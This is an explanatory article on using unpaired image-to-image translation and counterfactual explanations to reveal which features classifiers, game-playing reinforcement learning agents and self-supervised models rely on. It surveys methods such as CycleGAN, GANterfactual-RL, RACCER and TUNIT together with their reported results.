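# Using image translation between unlabeled domains to find the concepts a model has learned

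## How unpaired image translation works and why it might reveal a model's concepts

Unpaired image-to-image translation is a machine-learning technique for turning one kind of picture into another without learning from before-and-after examples. The best-known case turns horses into zebras. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained a system called CycleGAN on 939 photographs of wild horses and 1,177 photographs of zebras from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled pictures. No horse photograph had a matching zebra photograph, and nobody marked what distinguishes a zebra from a horse. When the method works, it takes a photograph of a horse and returns much the same scene, with the animal in the same pose but with black and white stripes.

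Researchers call each pile a domain, meaning a set of images that they treat as samples from one distribution. Horses and zebras are unlabeled domains because no pairs or annotations record what differs between them. The system that converts an image from one domain to the other is a translator. Since no annotation mentioned stripes, the translator must have learned them by comparing the two piles. This suggests a way to study another model. If that model tells the two piles apart, the translator's changes might show which features it uses, including features that nobody had thought to look for.

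The difference a translator learns between two domains may not be the one a person would name. In one of the failure cases that Zhu and colleagues show, a man riding a horse comes out striped along with the horse. *Attention-GAN for Object Transfiguration in Wild Images* (2018) shows CycleGAN turning men's faces into black and white stripes, and Zhang, Pfister and Li (2019), in *Harmonic Unpaired Image-to-image Translation*, point to patches of background that take on a zebra-like texture. Zhu and colleagues attribute the striped rider to the lack of training photographs of people riding horses or zebras, which seems right. A person can easily separate "put stripes on the horse" from "put stripes on the horse and whatever is sitting on it" because they know what a rider is. But the two rules give the same result on photographs of riderless horses, so the training photographs could not determine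 which one the model learned.

### The CycleGAN objective

CycleGAN combines two kinds of neural network, generators and discriminators. A generator outputs an image, and in image translation it also takes one as input. A discriminator is a classifier (a network that takes an image and returns a probability for each class) with only two classes, real photograph and generator output. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator classifies its images as real. Two networks trained against each other this way form a generative adversarial network, the "GAN" in the name.

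CycleGAN has two such pairs. Write $X$ for the horses and $Y$ for the zebras. Generator $G$ turns horses into zebras and faces a discriminator $D_Y$; generator $F$ turns zebras into horses and faces $D_X$. The adversarial loss for the first pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

where $D_Y(\cdot)$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that an image is a real zebra photograph. The left-hand term is high when real zebras score near 1, and the right-hand term is high when generated zebras score near 0. Training adjusts $D_Y$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it. $G$ affects only the right-hand term, and the way to lower that is to output images that $D_Y$ scores as real. An identical loss with the roles swapped trains $F$ against $D_X$. (In their actual runs Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with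 squared errors, which made training more stable, and their discriminators judged overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels.)

The adversarial losses reward output that looks as if it belongs in the target domain, regardless of whether it corresponds to the input. A generator could satisfy them perfectly by matching each horse with an arbitrary zebra, since infinitely many mappings produce the right distribution of zebras. It could also collapse and return the same image for every input. Zhu and colleagues saw this collapse when they trained a system with adversarial losses alone on street photographs and color-coded maps of what each photograph contains. The system produced the same map for every photograph. Those maps still got 53% of pixels right, compared with 58% for the full method, presumably because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides.

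The cycle-consistency loss ties the output to the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. A horse that goes to zebra and back should return as the same horse in the same photograph, much as a sentence that goes from English to French and back should still be the same sentence. The loss rewards translations that keep whatever $F$ needs to rebuild the original, such as the pose, the lighting and the hills behind. (Whether a person can see that information in the translated image is another matter, which a later section takes up.) The full objective adds the pieces, with a weight $\lambda$ that Zhu and colleagues set to 10:

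$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F)$$

For some tasks they added an identity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(y) - y\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(x) - x\|_1\big]$$

The identity loss penalizes each generator for changing an image that already belongs to its target domain. For example, the horse-to-zebra generator should return an image of a zebra unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used this loss, at half the weight of the cycle loss, for turning Monet's paintings into photographs and for altering the focus of flower photographs. Their training details do not mention it for horses and zebras. Without it, the system often turned paintings of daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets. The adversarial loss permits this because a sunset photograph is still a realistic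 photograph, and the cycle loss permits it because the reverse generator can easily undo a shift in tint. Someone using those translations to learn how paintings differ from photographs would have wrongly concluded that photographs are taken in the evening.

CycleGAN often succeeded when the domains differed in color and texture, but mostly failed when they differed in shape. For example, it barely altered the dogs when translating dogs into cats. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the design of their generators, which they had tuned for changes of appearance.

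The image quality in that paper reflects methods that are now nearly ten years old. *PRISM* (2026) traces the development from CycleGAN to translators built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and on flow matching, which learns a velocity field that moves images along a path from one distribution to another. Translating between horses and zebras is still a standard test. *UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen methods by Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones (lower is better). From horse to zebra, CycleGAN scored 68.5 and the paper's own flow-based translator scored 33.1. Translating zebras into horses is harder, and CycleGAN scored 152.6 and the new method 116.8.

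The logic has changed less. Zhou and colleagues' translator still relies on adversarial losses and a cycle loss. In a stripped-down version of it, adding the cycle loss to the adversarial losses lowered the horse-to-zebra score from 55.2 to 45.6. Zhou and colleagues also start from the same problem as the 2017 paper, that matching the target distribution does not determine how any particular image should be translated.

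### Counterfactual explanations

The idea of explaining a model by altering its input comes from a different literature. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) considers people affected by automated decisions, such as an applicant refused a loan. The applicant earned £30,000 a year, and the bank's system would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output. Finding one requires only running the model on altered inputs, with no knowledge of its internals.

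As an optimization problem, with $f$ the model under study, $x$ the original input and $y'$ the output one wants instead, it reads

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\kappa}\; \kappa\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalizes an altered input $x'$ whose output differs from the target $y'$, and $d$ penalizes distance from the original input $x$. The weight $\kappa$ rises during the search until the output is close enough to $y'$. The result is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output. The difference between $x$ and $x'$ is the explanation, but it is only partial. Wachter and colleagues warn that if a counterfactual doesn't change an attribute, that isn't evidence that the attribute was irrelevant to the decision, since other counterfactuals may change it.

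Their experiments show that the search for counterfactuals can produce invalid values when nothing keeps $x'$ realistic. They trained a small network to predict law students' grades from previous grades, an entrance-exam score and race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. The search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −1.0. With tabular data, this is easy to fix by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result.

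No such list of permitted values exists for photographs. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and an optimizer can change nearly all of them by amounts too small to see, yet together large enough to make the classifier put the image in a different class. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same constrained optimization problem. Wachter and colleagues had also noticed the overlap. They suggested that adversarial images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for photographs until someone could characterize that space.

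Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) explain in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that optimizing pixels against an ordinary classifier produces changes that people perceive as noise and can't act on. The same procedure yields visible, meaningful edits if the classifier has been hardened against adversarial attack. But hardening tends to reduce accuracy, and the hardened classifier is a different model from the one that needed explaining. Jeanneret and colleagues instead passed each candidate image through a diffusion model before it reached the classifier. Adding a little noise and then removing it strips out the fine patterns that adversarial attacks depend on, so the search has to change the output in some other way.

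Recent work writes the requirement into the definition. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, use the form

$$x_1 = \arg\min_{x'} d(x', x_0) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad f(x') = y_1 \neq y_0 \;\text{ and }\; q_{y_1}(x') \geq \varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $y_0$ its class, and $q_{y_1}(x')$ the probability density of the altered image among real images of the target class. Without the condition on $q$, they note, the formula describes an adversarial example. Nobody knows $q$ for photographs, so a generative model trained on real images has to stand in for it.

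An unpaired translator is one such stand-in. Its adversarial loss pushes the output towards real images of the target class, and cycle consistency discourages it from discarding the original. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *GANterfactual*, argue that unpaired translation and counterfactual explanation share a goal, which is to alter the features that matter for class membership and keep the rest. Plain CycleGAN doesn't use $f$, so they added an extra loss, the squared error between the classifier's output on a translated image and full confidence in the target class. For a classifier that sorted chest X-rays into healthy lungs and pneumonia, this loss raised the flip rate (the share of translated images that the model under study assigns to the target class) from 37.75% to 94.68%.

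An image edited with a generative model depends on both that model and the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects that it can be hard to tell whether a given change reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generative model's image prior or an artifact of the optimization.

### From a translated image to a claim about a model

A case from ophthalmology shows why people accept that drawback. Diabetic macular edema is a thickening of the retina, and doctors need a three-dimensional scan to diagnose it properly. Earlier researchers had trained a network to predict the scan-based diagnosis from flat photographs of the eye. It did much better than the same network trained on doctors' readings of those photographs, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.74 (AUC is the chance that a random diseased eye scores higher than a random healthy one).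 So the photographs contained a signal that the doctors had missed. Heatmaps of the network's attention highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, but didn't show which features of it the network was using.

Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, trained a modified CycleGAN to turn photographs of diseased eyes into photographs of healthy ones, and the reverse. They gave each generator a direct path from input to output, which made it easy to copy pixels unrelated to the disease. They kept the prediction network out of the translator's training so that no class information could pass straight into the translation, and used it afterwards to check that translated eyes moved towards the other class. The changes from a single translation were too small to see, so they applied the translator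 up to four times in a row. Two changes then became visible in translations towards disease. Yellow deposits called hard exudates, which doctors already look for, appeared, and the fovea, the small pit at the center of the macula, grew brighter, which no one had been looking for.

To get from altered photographs to the statement "this network uses the brightness of the fovea", one needs five premises.

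1. The split between the domains carries the concept of interest. If the question is what a network treats as edema, then edema, as the network treats it, has to be among the things that differ between the two piles. Human labels can make the split, and so can the model under study, as when Sevellec and colleagues sort images by their classifier's own predictions.

2. The translator changes only what separates the domains. A feature whose distribution differs between the two piles is a distinguishing feature. This premise holds that every visible change is a change in some distinguishing feature, and that the translator leaves the rest of the picture alone.

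3. The translator changes everything that separates the domains. If diseased eyes differ from healthy ones in four respects, all four show up in the translations.

4. What the translator changes is what the model under study uses. The model has to respond to the features that the translator alters, so that they are class-defining features: changing one of them, with everything else held fixed, changes the class that the model assigns.

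5. A person can read the change correctly. Someone looks at the pair of images and says "the fovea is brighter", and this has to be an accurate description of what changed.

Each premise prevents a different mistake. If the translator changes more than the distinguishing features, the list of what the model might use will include false entries, as would happen with the sunset photographs. If it changes less, the list will miss true entries, and the images won't show what is missing. Without the premise about the model under study, the list describes only the two sets of images.

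For some purposes, a description of the two sets is enough. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) separate what two medical datasets share from what is particular to each, and make counterfactuals by swapping only the particular part. They use no classifier, which they consider an advantage because a classifier that relies on shortcuts would pass them on to the images. Such shortcuts are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to what the label stands for. Keeping them out helps someone who wants a faithful picture of a disease, but someone auditing the classifier wants to find them.

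## Where the domains come from when nobody has labeled them

Someone has to sort the images into two domains before a translator can be trained on them. ImageNet's labelers did this for horses and zebras, so a translator trained on those images learns what separates the pictures people called horses from the ones they called zebras. However good its translations are, they can't show what another model treats as a zebra. The first premise requires the two domains to differ in the concept of interest, and whether they do depends on who or what sorted the images.

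Someone studying a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could sort the X-rays by the diagnoses in the dataset or by the classifier's own predictions. The first split reflects the doctors' concept of pneumonia, and the second reflects the classifier's. In practice, the choice may make little difference. If the classifier agrees with the doctors on 98% of the X-rays, the two splits are nearly the same, and the translator will learn nearly the same changes from either. The classifier's peculiarities show up in the other 2%, which gives the translator little to learn from.

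With some models, there is no such choice. An agent that plays a game has no dataset of correct answers, so one can only sort game screens by the action the agent takes, and the split reflects the agent's concept. A network trained without labels produces neither actions nor predictions, only a list of numbers for each image, called a representation. The only way to split the images is to group those with similar numbers. These groups, or clusters, reflect the representation's concepts, if it has any.

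### Sorting game screens by what the agent does

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treated the explanation of such an agent as an image translation problem. If $S$ is the set of game states and $\pi(s)$ is the action that the agent takes in state $s$, the domain for action $a_i$ is

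$$A_i = \{s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i\}$$

All the screens on which a Pacman agent goes left form one domain, and those on which it goes right form another. To find out why the agent went left on a particular screen, one translates that screen into the "right" domain and looks at what changed. In one example, the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. On the translated screen it does, and a ghost has disappeared. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not simply missed the path.

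CycleGAN needs a separate generator for each direction between each pair of domains, which for five actions would mean 20 generators. Huber and colleagues used StarGAN, which has a single generator $G(s, a')$ that takes both an image and a target domain. Its discriminator has two outputs: $D_{src}$ scores how real an image looks, and $D_{cls}$ predicts the agent's action. The adversarial loss is

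$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{s}[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{s}} D_{src}(\hat{s})\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

The first two terms measure the gap between the average scores of real and generated screens, which the discriminator tries to widen and the generator to narrow. The third keeps the discriminator's score from changing too steeply from one image to the next, which makes training more stable. Two classification losses bring in the actions:

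$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

The one on the left trains the discriminator to predict, from a real screen, which action the agent took. The one on the right trains the generator to produce screens for which the discriminator predicts the target action. Finally, a reconstruction loss does the work of cycle consistency, with the same generator making both trips:

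$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\big[\|s - G(G(s,a'),a)\|_1\big]$$

The discriminator minimizes $-\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\mathcal{L}^{a}_{cls}$ and the generator minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\mathcal{L}^{a'}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\mathcal{L}_{rec}$, with $\lambda_{cls} = 1$ and $\lambda_{rec} = 10$.

The only information about the agent in these formulas is its recorded actions, so the method works on any agent whose actions one can record, with no access to its internals. However, the generator learns to satisfy $D_{cls}$, which only imitates the agent, so one still has to feed the translated screen to the real agent and see what it does.

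Because the actions are the labels, the quality of the recording matters a lot. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a trained agent tends to repeat a few good routes and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random 20% of the time to reach more varied situations, then discarded the screens where the action was random, since these would land in a domain the agent hadn't chosen. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of screens per action. For one Pacman agent, this cut 400,000 screens to about 40,000. When they skipped the cleaning for another, the flip rate fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and the share of pixel values that the translator left unchanged fell from 73% to 50%. They skipped all the steps at once, so it isn't clear which one matters most.

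### Flip rates and the hidden cannon

The method they compared theirs with comes from Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. It also produces an altered game screen, but by a more roundabout route. An encoder compresses the screen while a discriminator penalizes it for keeping any information about the agent's action. A generator then rebuilds the screen from this compressed code plus the agent's action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the screen. To choose realistic probabilities, Olson and colleagues search near the agent's own internal activations:

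$$\min_{u}\; \big\|u - e(h)\big\|^2 + \log\big(1 - p(d(u))\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations that the original screen produces in one of the agent's last layers, $e$ compresses them, $d$ expands the compressed version $u$, and $p$ is the probability that the agent then takes the target action. The search finds nearby activations that would lead to the target action. The generator then turns these into a picture, but the training never tests whether the agent takes the target action when given that picture.

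Often it doesn't, as the flip rates that Huber and colleagues measured show:

| Agent | Huber and colleagues | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Pacman, rewarded only for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Pacman, rewarded for not dying to ghosts | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Space Invaders, own cannon hidden | 0.53 | 0.17 |

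The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six. If each action was the target equally often in the test, a generator whose output didn't depend on the target would score about 0.20 for Pacman and 0.17 for Space Invaders, so most of the older method's results are close to chance. The newer method is clearly better than chance, but about half of its images still don't lead the agent to choose the action they are supposed to explain.

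Some of those failures may come from the image format. These agents receive the last four frames of the game, which lets them detect movement, while the translator works with single frames. Huber and colleagues copied each translated frame four times before feeding it to the agent, so the agent received a scene in which nothing moves. If an agent turns left because a ghost is approaching, and not merely because one is nearby, neither domain contains the feature it uses.

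The last agent in the table is a test with a known answer, because Olson and colleagues trained it with its own cannon blanked out of the screen. It scored about as well as the normal agent, and people couldn't reliably tell the two apart from videos. The cannon never moves in the counterfactuals that Olson and colleagues made for this agent. Huber and colleagues' translator also leaves the cannon in place for this agent, but sometimes moves it for the normal one. This result is encouraging, but it wasn't guaranteed. The cannon's position depends on the agent's earlier moves, so it could easily have correlated with the next action, and a translator that learns whatever separates the domains would then have moved it.

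Thirty people who were not machine-learning experts looked at Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals for both agents. Beforehand, 57% correctly picked the flawed agent from the videos, and none could identify the flaw. Afterwards 90% picked the right agent and 60% identified the flaw. Another 30 people saw real screens, chosen as the closest match among 25 million frames in which the agent took a different action. Their success rate went from 63% to 47%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Real frames are perfectly realistic, but they differ from the original in many ways at once, and one of the examples even moved the cannon. (For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues also doubled a training weight so that the changes would be easier to see, so this was not quite an off-the-shelf test.)

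Images with a flip rate of 0.17 helped a surprising number of people. Huber and colleagues' explanation is that finding this flaw only requires noticing that one object never changes while the others often do. Finding out what an agent does with the objects it can see should be harder.

### What people learned from the Pacman agents

Huber and colleagues tested that with the three Pacman agents, which played differently because they had different rewards. Participants saw five screens per agent and the action it took on each. One group saw only these, another also saw counterfactuals from the older method, and a third saw counterfactuals from the new one. All participants then chose up to two objects from a list, such as ghosts or power pills, as the most important to each agent's strategy. With one point available per agent, the average score was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the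 older method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method's group scored higher than both other groups, and the differences were statistically significant.

Two features of the study weaken this result somewhat. Each group began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded anyone who gave nonsensical answers, rushed, or never looked at the counterfactuals. The group without counterfactuals couldn't fail the last check and kept all 30 members, while the group with the new method kept 23, so some of the gain may come from removing less attentive people from one group only. Participants also chose from a list of named objects, and recognizing which of them mattered is easier than noticing something nobody had listed.

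Counterfactuals helped participants understand the agents, but didn't help them choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. The agent trained to avoid ghosts survived about nine times as long as the one with standard rewards but scored less than half as many points, though people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

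The counterfactuals also didn't make participants more satisfied. On a five-point scale, satisfaction during the first task averaged 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with the older method, and the new method didn't raise it above either group. Some participants complained about visual artifacts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a pair of examples in which the agent is supposed to go left instead of right. Pacman is missing from the older method's image, which makes it hard to tell why the agent would go left, and is partly visible in the newer method's image. The survey found only five methods that explain an agent through altered states.

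### When the agent has no clear concept

Sorting by actions relies on the agent's actions following some pattern. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, argue that this fails for poorly trained agents, because their choices are partly random and the domains are therefore hard to tell apart. They trained agents on two small grid games for a tenth of the usual time and applied Huber and colleagues' method. In one game, Frozen Lake, the flip rate was 0.46 for the fully trained agent and 0.20 for the undertrained one. In the other, where the agent has to shoot a dragon, the flip rate barely changed (0.58 to 0.55), but the share of counterfactuals that obeyed the rules of the game fell from 76% to 47%.

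A half-trained network's domains may not be quite "random", since the network normally gives the same answer to the same input. They probably have irregular borders that follow no simple feature, which is just as bad for a translator. This is also a problem for using the method to debug agents, because agents that need debugging often haven't learned their task properly. The evidence is thin, though, because both games are tiny, and Gajcin and Dusparic themselves suspect that a method built for images is at a disadvantage there.

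Their alternative, RACCER, searches the game itself instead of using a translator. It runs the game forward from the original state, builds a tree of possible action sequences, and looks for a state in which the agent takes the target action. It prefers states that the agent could reach quickly, that it would be likely to reach under its own policy, and in which it would still take the target action despite chance events in the game. The search discards everything else, so it returns only real game states with the right action. For the fully trained agents, it found a counterfactual for 75% of requests in the dragon game and 81% in Frozen Lake. Many of the failed requests were for an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. A translator would still produce a picture in such cases, with no sign that it shows something impossible.

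In a user study with 121 participants, people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agents' actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen the translator's. The RACCER group was no better at choosing between agents. RACCER's search also needs a copy of the environment, which is easy to get for a grid game but harder for a car. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) offers both methods in one software library, with a version of the translator that accepts inputs other than images.

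Even when an agent is well trained, its actions may be the wrong basis for sorting states into domains. In an earlier survey, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same two researchers point out that both image-based methods explain a single action by the features of a single state, although actions usually belong to longer plans. Someone in a self-driving car is more likely to ask why the car took this route than why the steering angle changed slightly. An agent might also turn left in one place to escape a ghost and in another to reach a pill. Sorting by action puts both cases in the same domain, and the translator has no labels to distinguish them.

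### Sorting images by cluster

Clustering can produce finer domains, and it needs neither actions nor classes. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of cluster centers. It assigns each item to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments settle. Several researchers have built counterfactual explanations for such clusters, mostly for tables of data. Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering*, show that for k-means one can simply write the answer down. Let $y$ be an item in a cluster with center $m_s$, and let $m_t$ be the center of the target cluster. The nearest point on the border between the two clusters is

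$$z^* = y - \frac{y^\top v - c}{\|v\|^2}\,v, \qquad v = m_s - m_t, \quad c = \frac{\|m_s\|^2 - \|m_t\|^2}{2}$$

The item moves in the direction from its own cluster's center to the other's, just far enough to reach the border. Every member of the cluster moves in the same direction, but by a different distance. This is a sensible explanation for a table of measurements, but for images it means adding part of the difference between two average pictures. Between a cluster of zeros and a cluster of twos, the result is a blend of the two digits.

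Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, handle a wider range of clustering algorithms by searching for altered items and scoring how close each one comes to the target cluster. On one set of customer data, this graded score led to a counterfactual in every trial, while a score that only recorded success or failure did so in 63%. They tested only tabular data, and note that images might first need clustering in a feature space where the changes make sense. A useful rule from *ExDBSCAN* (2026) is to freeze the clusters before altering any item. If the algorithm re-clusters the data with the altered item included, clusters can merge or new ones appear, so the explanation would describe a different set of clusters. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) describes the research on counterfactuals for clustering as limited and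 largely disconnected.

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) looks for clusters within a class of images. It starts from a diffusion autoencoder, which turns an image into one code for its main content and another for fine random detail, and can turn the two codes back into the image. It runs k-means on the content codes of one class and trains a linear classifier to tell the resulting clusters apart. The classifier's weights for cluster $j$ give a direction $w_j$. Adding a multiple of $w_j$ to an image's content code, $z' = z + \alpha w_j$, and decoding the result gives a version of the image moved towards that cluster.

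To test whether the clusters are meaningful, Jain and colleagues gave blond people and people with bangs the same label in a set of celebrity photographs. If the method works, one cluster's direction should turn hair blond and the other's should add bangs. They repeated this with three other pairs, such as smiling and looking young. A separate network detected the intended attribute in about 83% of the altered images, compared with 53% for an earlier method called DISSECT. This is good evidence that clusters can recover distinctions that the labels leave out. But Jain and colleagues knew there were two groups to find, which one normally wouldn't know, and their method still needs class labels. The clusters also come from the autoencoder's codes, and another model trained on the same merged label might rely on only one of the two attributes, or on neither.

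### Translators that find their own domains

Baek, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Truly Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, use no labels at all. They object that "unsupervised" translators like CycleGAN still need someone to sort the images into domains. Their system, TUNIT, takes a single unsorted set of images and learns to group them into domains and translate between those domains at the same time.

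A "guiding network" does the sorting. For each image $x$ it outputs the probability of each domain, and training maximizes the mutual information between its output for $x$ and its output for a randomly cropped or distorted copy of $x$:

$$I(\mathbf{P}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} P_{ij} \ln \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that the original is assigned to domain $i$ and the copy to domain $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the overall shares of those domains. The sum is largest when each image and its copy are always assigned to the same domain and the images are spread evenly over all the domains. A second branch of the network summarizes each image's style, such as the pattern of its fur. Its loss makes the summaries of an image and its copy more similar, and makes the summaries of other images more different from them. The generator then combines the pose of one image with the style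 of another.

The domains TUNIT discovered matched the human labels for 84% of images in a set of photographs of ten classes of animal faces, and for 85% in a set covering ten kinds of food. Its translations were about as good as those from the same translator trained with the true labels. On a version of Fréchet Inception Distance averaged over classes, where lower is better, TUNIT scored 47.7 on animals and 52.2 on food, and the translator trained with labels scored 46.2 and 57.6. The user has to choose the number of domains, but choosing too many does limited harm. For the ten animal classes, setting the number to 1,000 raised the score from 47.7 to 66.9, while setting it to one raised it to 129.6.

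The more interesting case is a set of face photographs with no obvious groups. TUNIT separated them into domains that included glasses and smiles, and learned to add or remove both. The photographs were unlabeled, so this comes close to finding features that no one named.

TUNIT doesn't reveal the concepts of an existing model, because its guiding network learns together with the generator. When Baek and colleagues cut off the adversarial feedback from the translation side, the score on animal faces worsened from 47.7 to 63.0. So the domains depend partly on what is easy for the system to translate. They also depend on how people chose to distort the copies of the images. Cropping an image shifts and enlarges what is in it, so a network that has to give the crop the same domain as the original learns to ignore position and size. TUNIT is a tool for exploring a collection of images, and it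 would need changes before it could be used to audit a model.

The purest version of the idea would start from an existing self-supervised model. One would cluster its representations of a large set of images, train a translator between two of the clusters, and see what the translator changes. No person would have chosen the classes or the features, and each change would be a candidate for a distinction the model had learned by itself.

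As a baseline for TUNIT, Baek and colleagues ran k-means on representations from MoCo v2, a self-supervised network, and trained their translator on the resulting clusters. The clusters agreed with the human labels for only 43% of animal images and 33% of food images, and the animal translations were much worse than TUNIT's. That made the clustering a poor way to sort images by breed or dish, which was their purpose. Someone studying MoCo v2 would want to know what the images in each cluster had in common instead. The translations might have shown this, but the paper doesn't pursue it. They wouldn't have been easy to interpret, because k-means returns as many clusters as one asks for, whether or not the representation has that many natural groups, so an odd cluster could be an artifact of the algorithm.

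As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that translates images between clusters of a self-supervised representation to learn what the representation encodes. The nearest recent work is *CI-JEPA* (2026), which measures how a self-supervised model's representation of a flower shifts when someone changes the background or covers the flower's center. Because people chose those edits in advance, the experiment can show how strongly the representation responds to the features they chose, but it can't discover features that nobody thought to test.

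## Features that separate two sets of images and features a model uses

Suppose the domains are well chosen and the translator changes everything that separates them and nothing else. Its translations then show the distinguishing features, which are those that differ between the two sets of images. Someone studying a classifier wants to know its class-defining features, which are those that change the class it assigns. The fourth premise is that the distinguishing features and the class-defining features are the same. They usually overlap, because a classifier learns to separate its classes by features that differ between them. But it may use only some of those features, if they are enough to classify the images correctly.

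Suppose a classifier separates drawings of red circles (class A) from drawings of blue squares (class B) by color alone, which is enough to get every drawing right. A translator trained on the same drawings to turn class A into class B has to change shape as well as color, because every real example of class B is a blue square and the discriminator would easily detect a blue circle. The classifier assigns every translated drawing to class B, so the flip rate is 100%. An observer who compares the drawings before and after translation will naturally conclude that the classifier relies on both color and shape, even though it ignores shape.

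Finding the mistake requires drawing an image that neither domain contains. If the red circle becomes a red square, this classifier still assigns it to class A, so shape alone makes no difference. The table shows how four possible classifiers would treat each combination.

| What the classifier assigns to class B | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything blue | A | B | A | B |
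| Anything square | A | B | B | A |
| Only blue squares | A | B | A | A |
| Anything blue or square | A | B | B | B |

All four classifiers give the same answer for every drawing in the dataset and every translation, so translations can't tell them apart, but the red square and the blue circle can. It also helps to change features in images from both classes. If a classifier assigns only blue squares to class B, changing either the color or the shape of a red circle leaves it in class A, as if neither feature mattered, but changing either one in a blue square moves it to class A.

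Changing one feature without changing others is much harder in photographs, so it matters how much we can conclude from the translations alone. That depends on how the translator is connected to the classifier.

### When the translator does the classifying

The gap between the two lists nearly closes if the translator is itself the model under study. Bowen and Wilson (2024), in *Image class translation*, built a classifier out of a translator. They translate each image into every one of $K$ classes, including the one it already belongs to, and measure how much each translation changes it:

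$$d_i = \|x - G_i(x)\|_1, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $G_i$ translates an image into class $i$. An image should change little when translated into its own class, so the simplest version of the classifier picks the class with the smallest distance. Other versions feed the $K$ distances into a small standard classifier.

Picking the smallest distance correctly classified microscope images of six types of bone marrow cell 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a conventional network. With three cell types, the figures were 92% and 89%. Telling melanomas from benign skin lesions was harder, and the conventional network did better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.80.

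In this design, every visible change is part of the decision, because every altered pixel adds to one of the distances. The skin lesion translator tended to give melanomas pale skin, dark corners and scale bars (the ruler markings that some clinics include in their photographs), and to give benign lesions pink skin. If it paints a scale bar onto a photograph that lacks one, the bar increases that photograph's distance from melanoma, and one could count the pixels to find out by how much. Sure enough, the benign lesions that the system mistook for melanomas tended to have pale skin, dark corners and scale bars. None of these is a property of the lesion. (It remains hard to say why the generator paints the bar in a given case, since the generator is a deep network too.)

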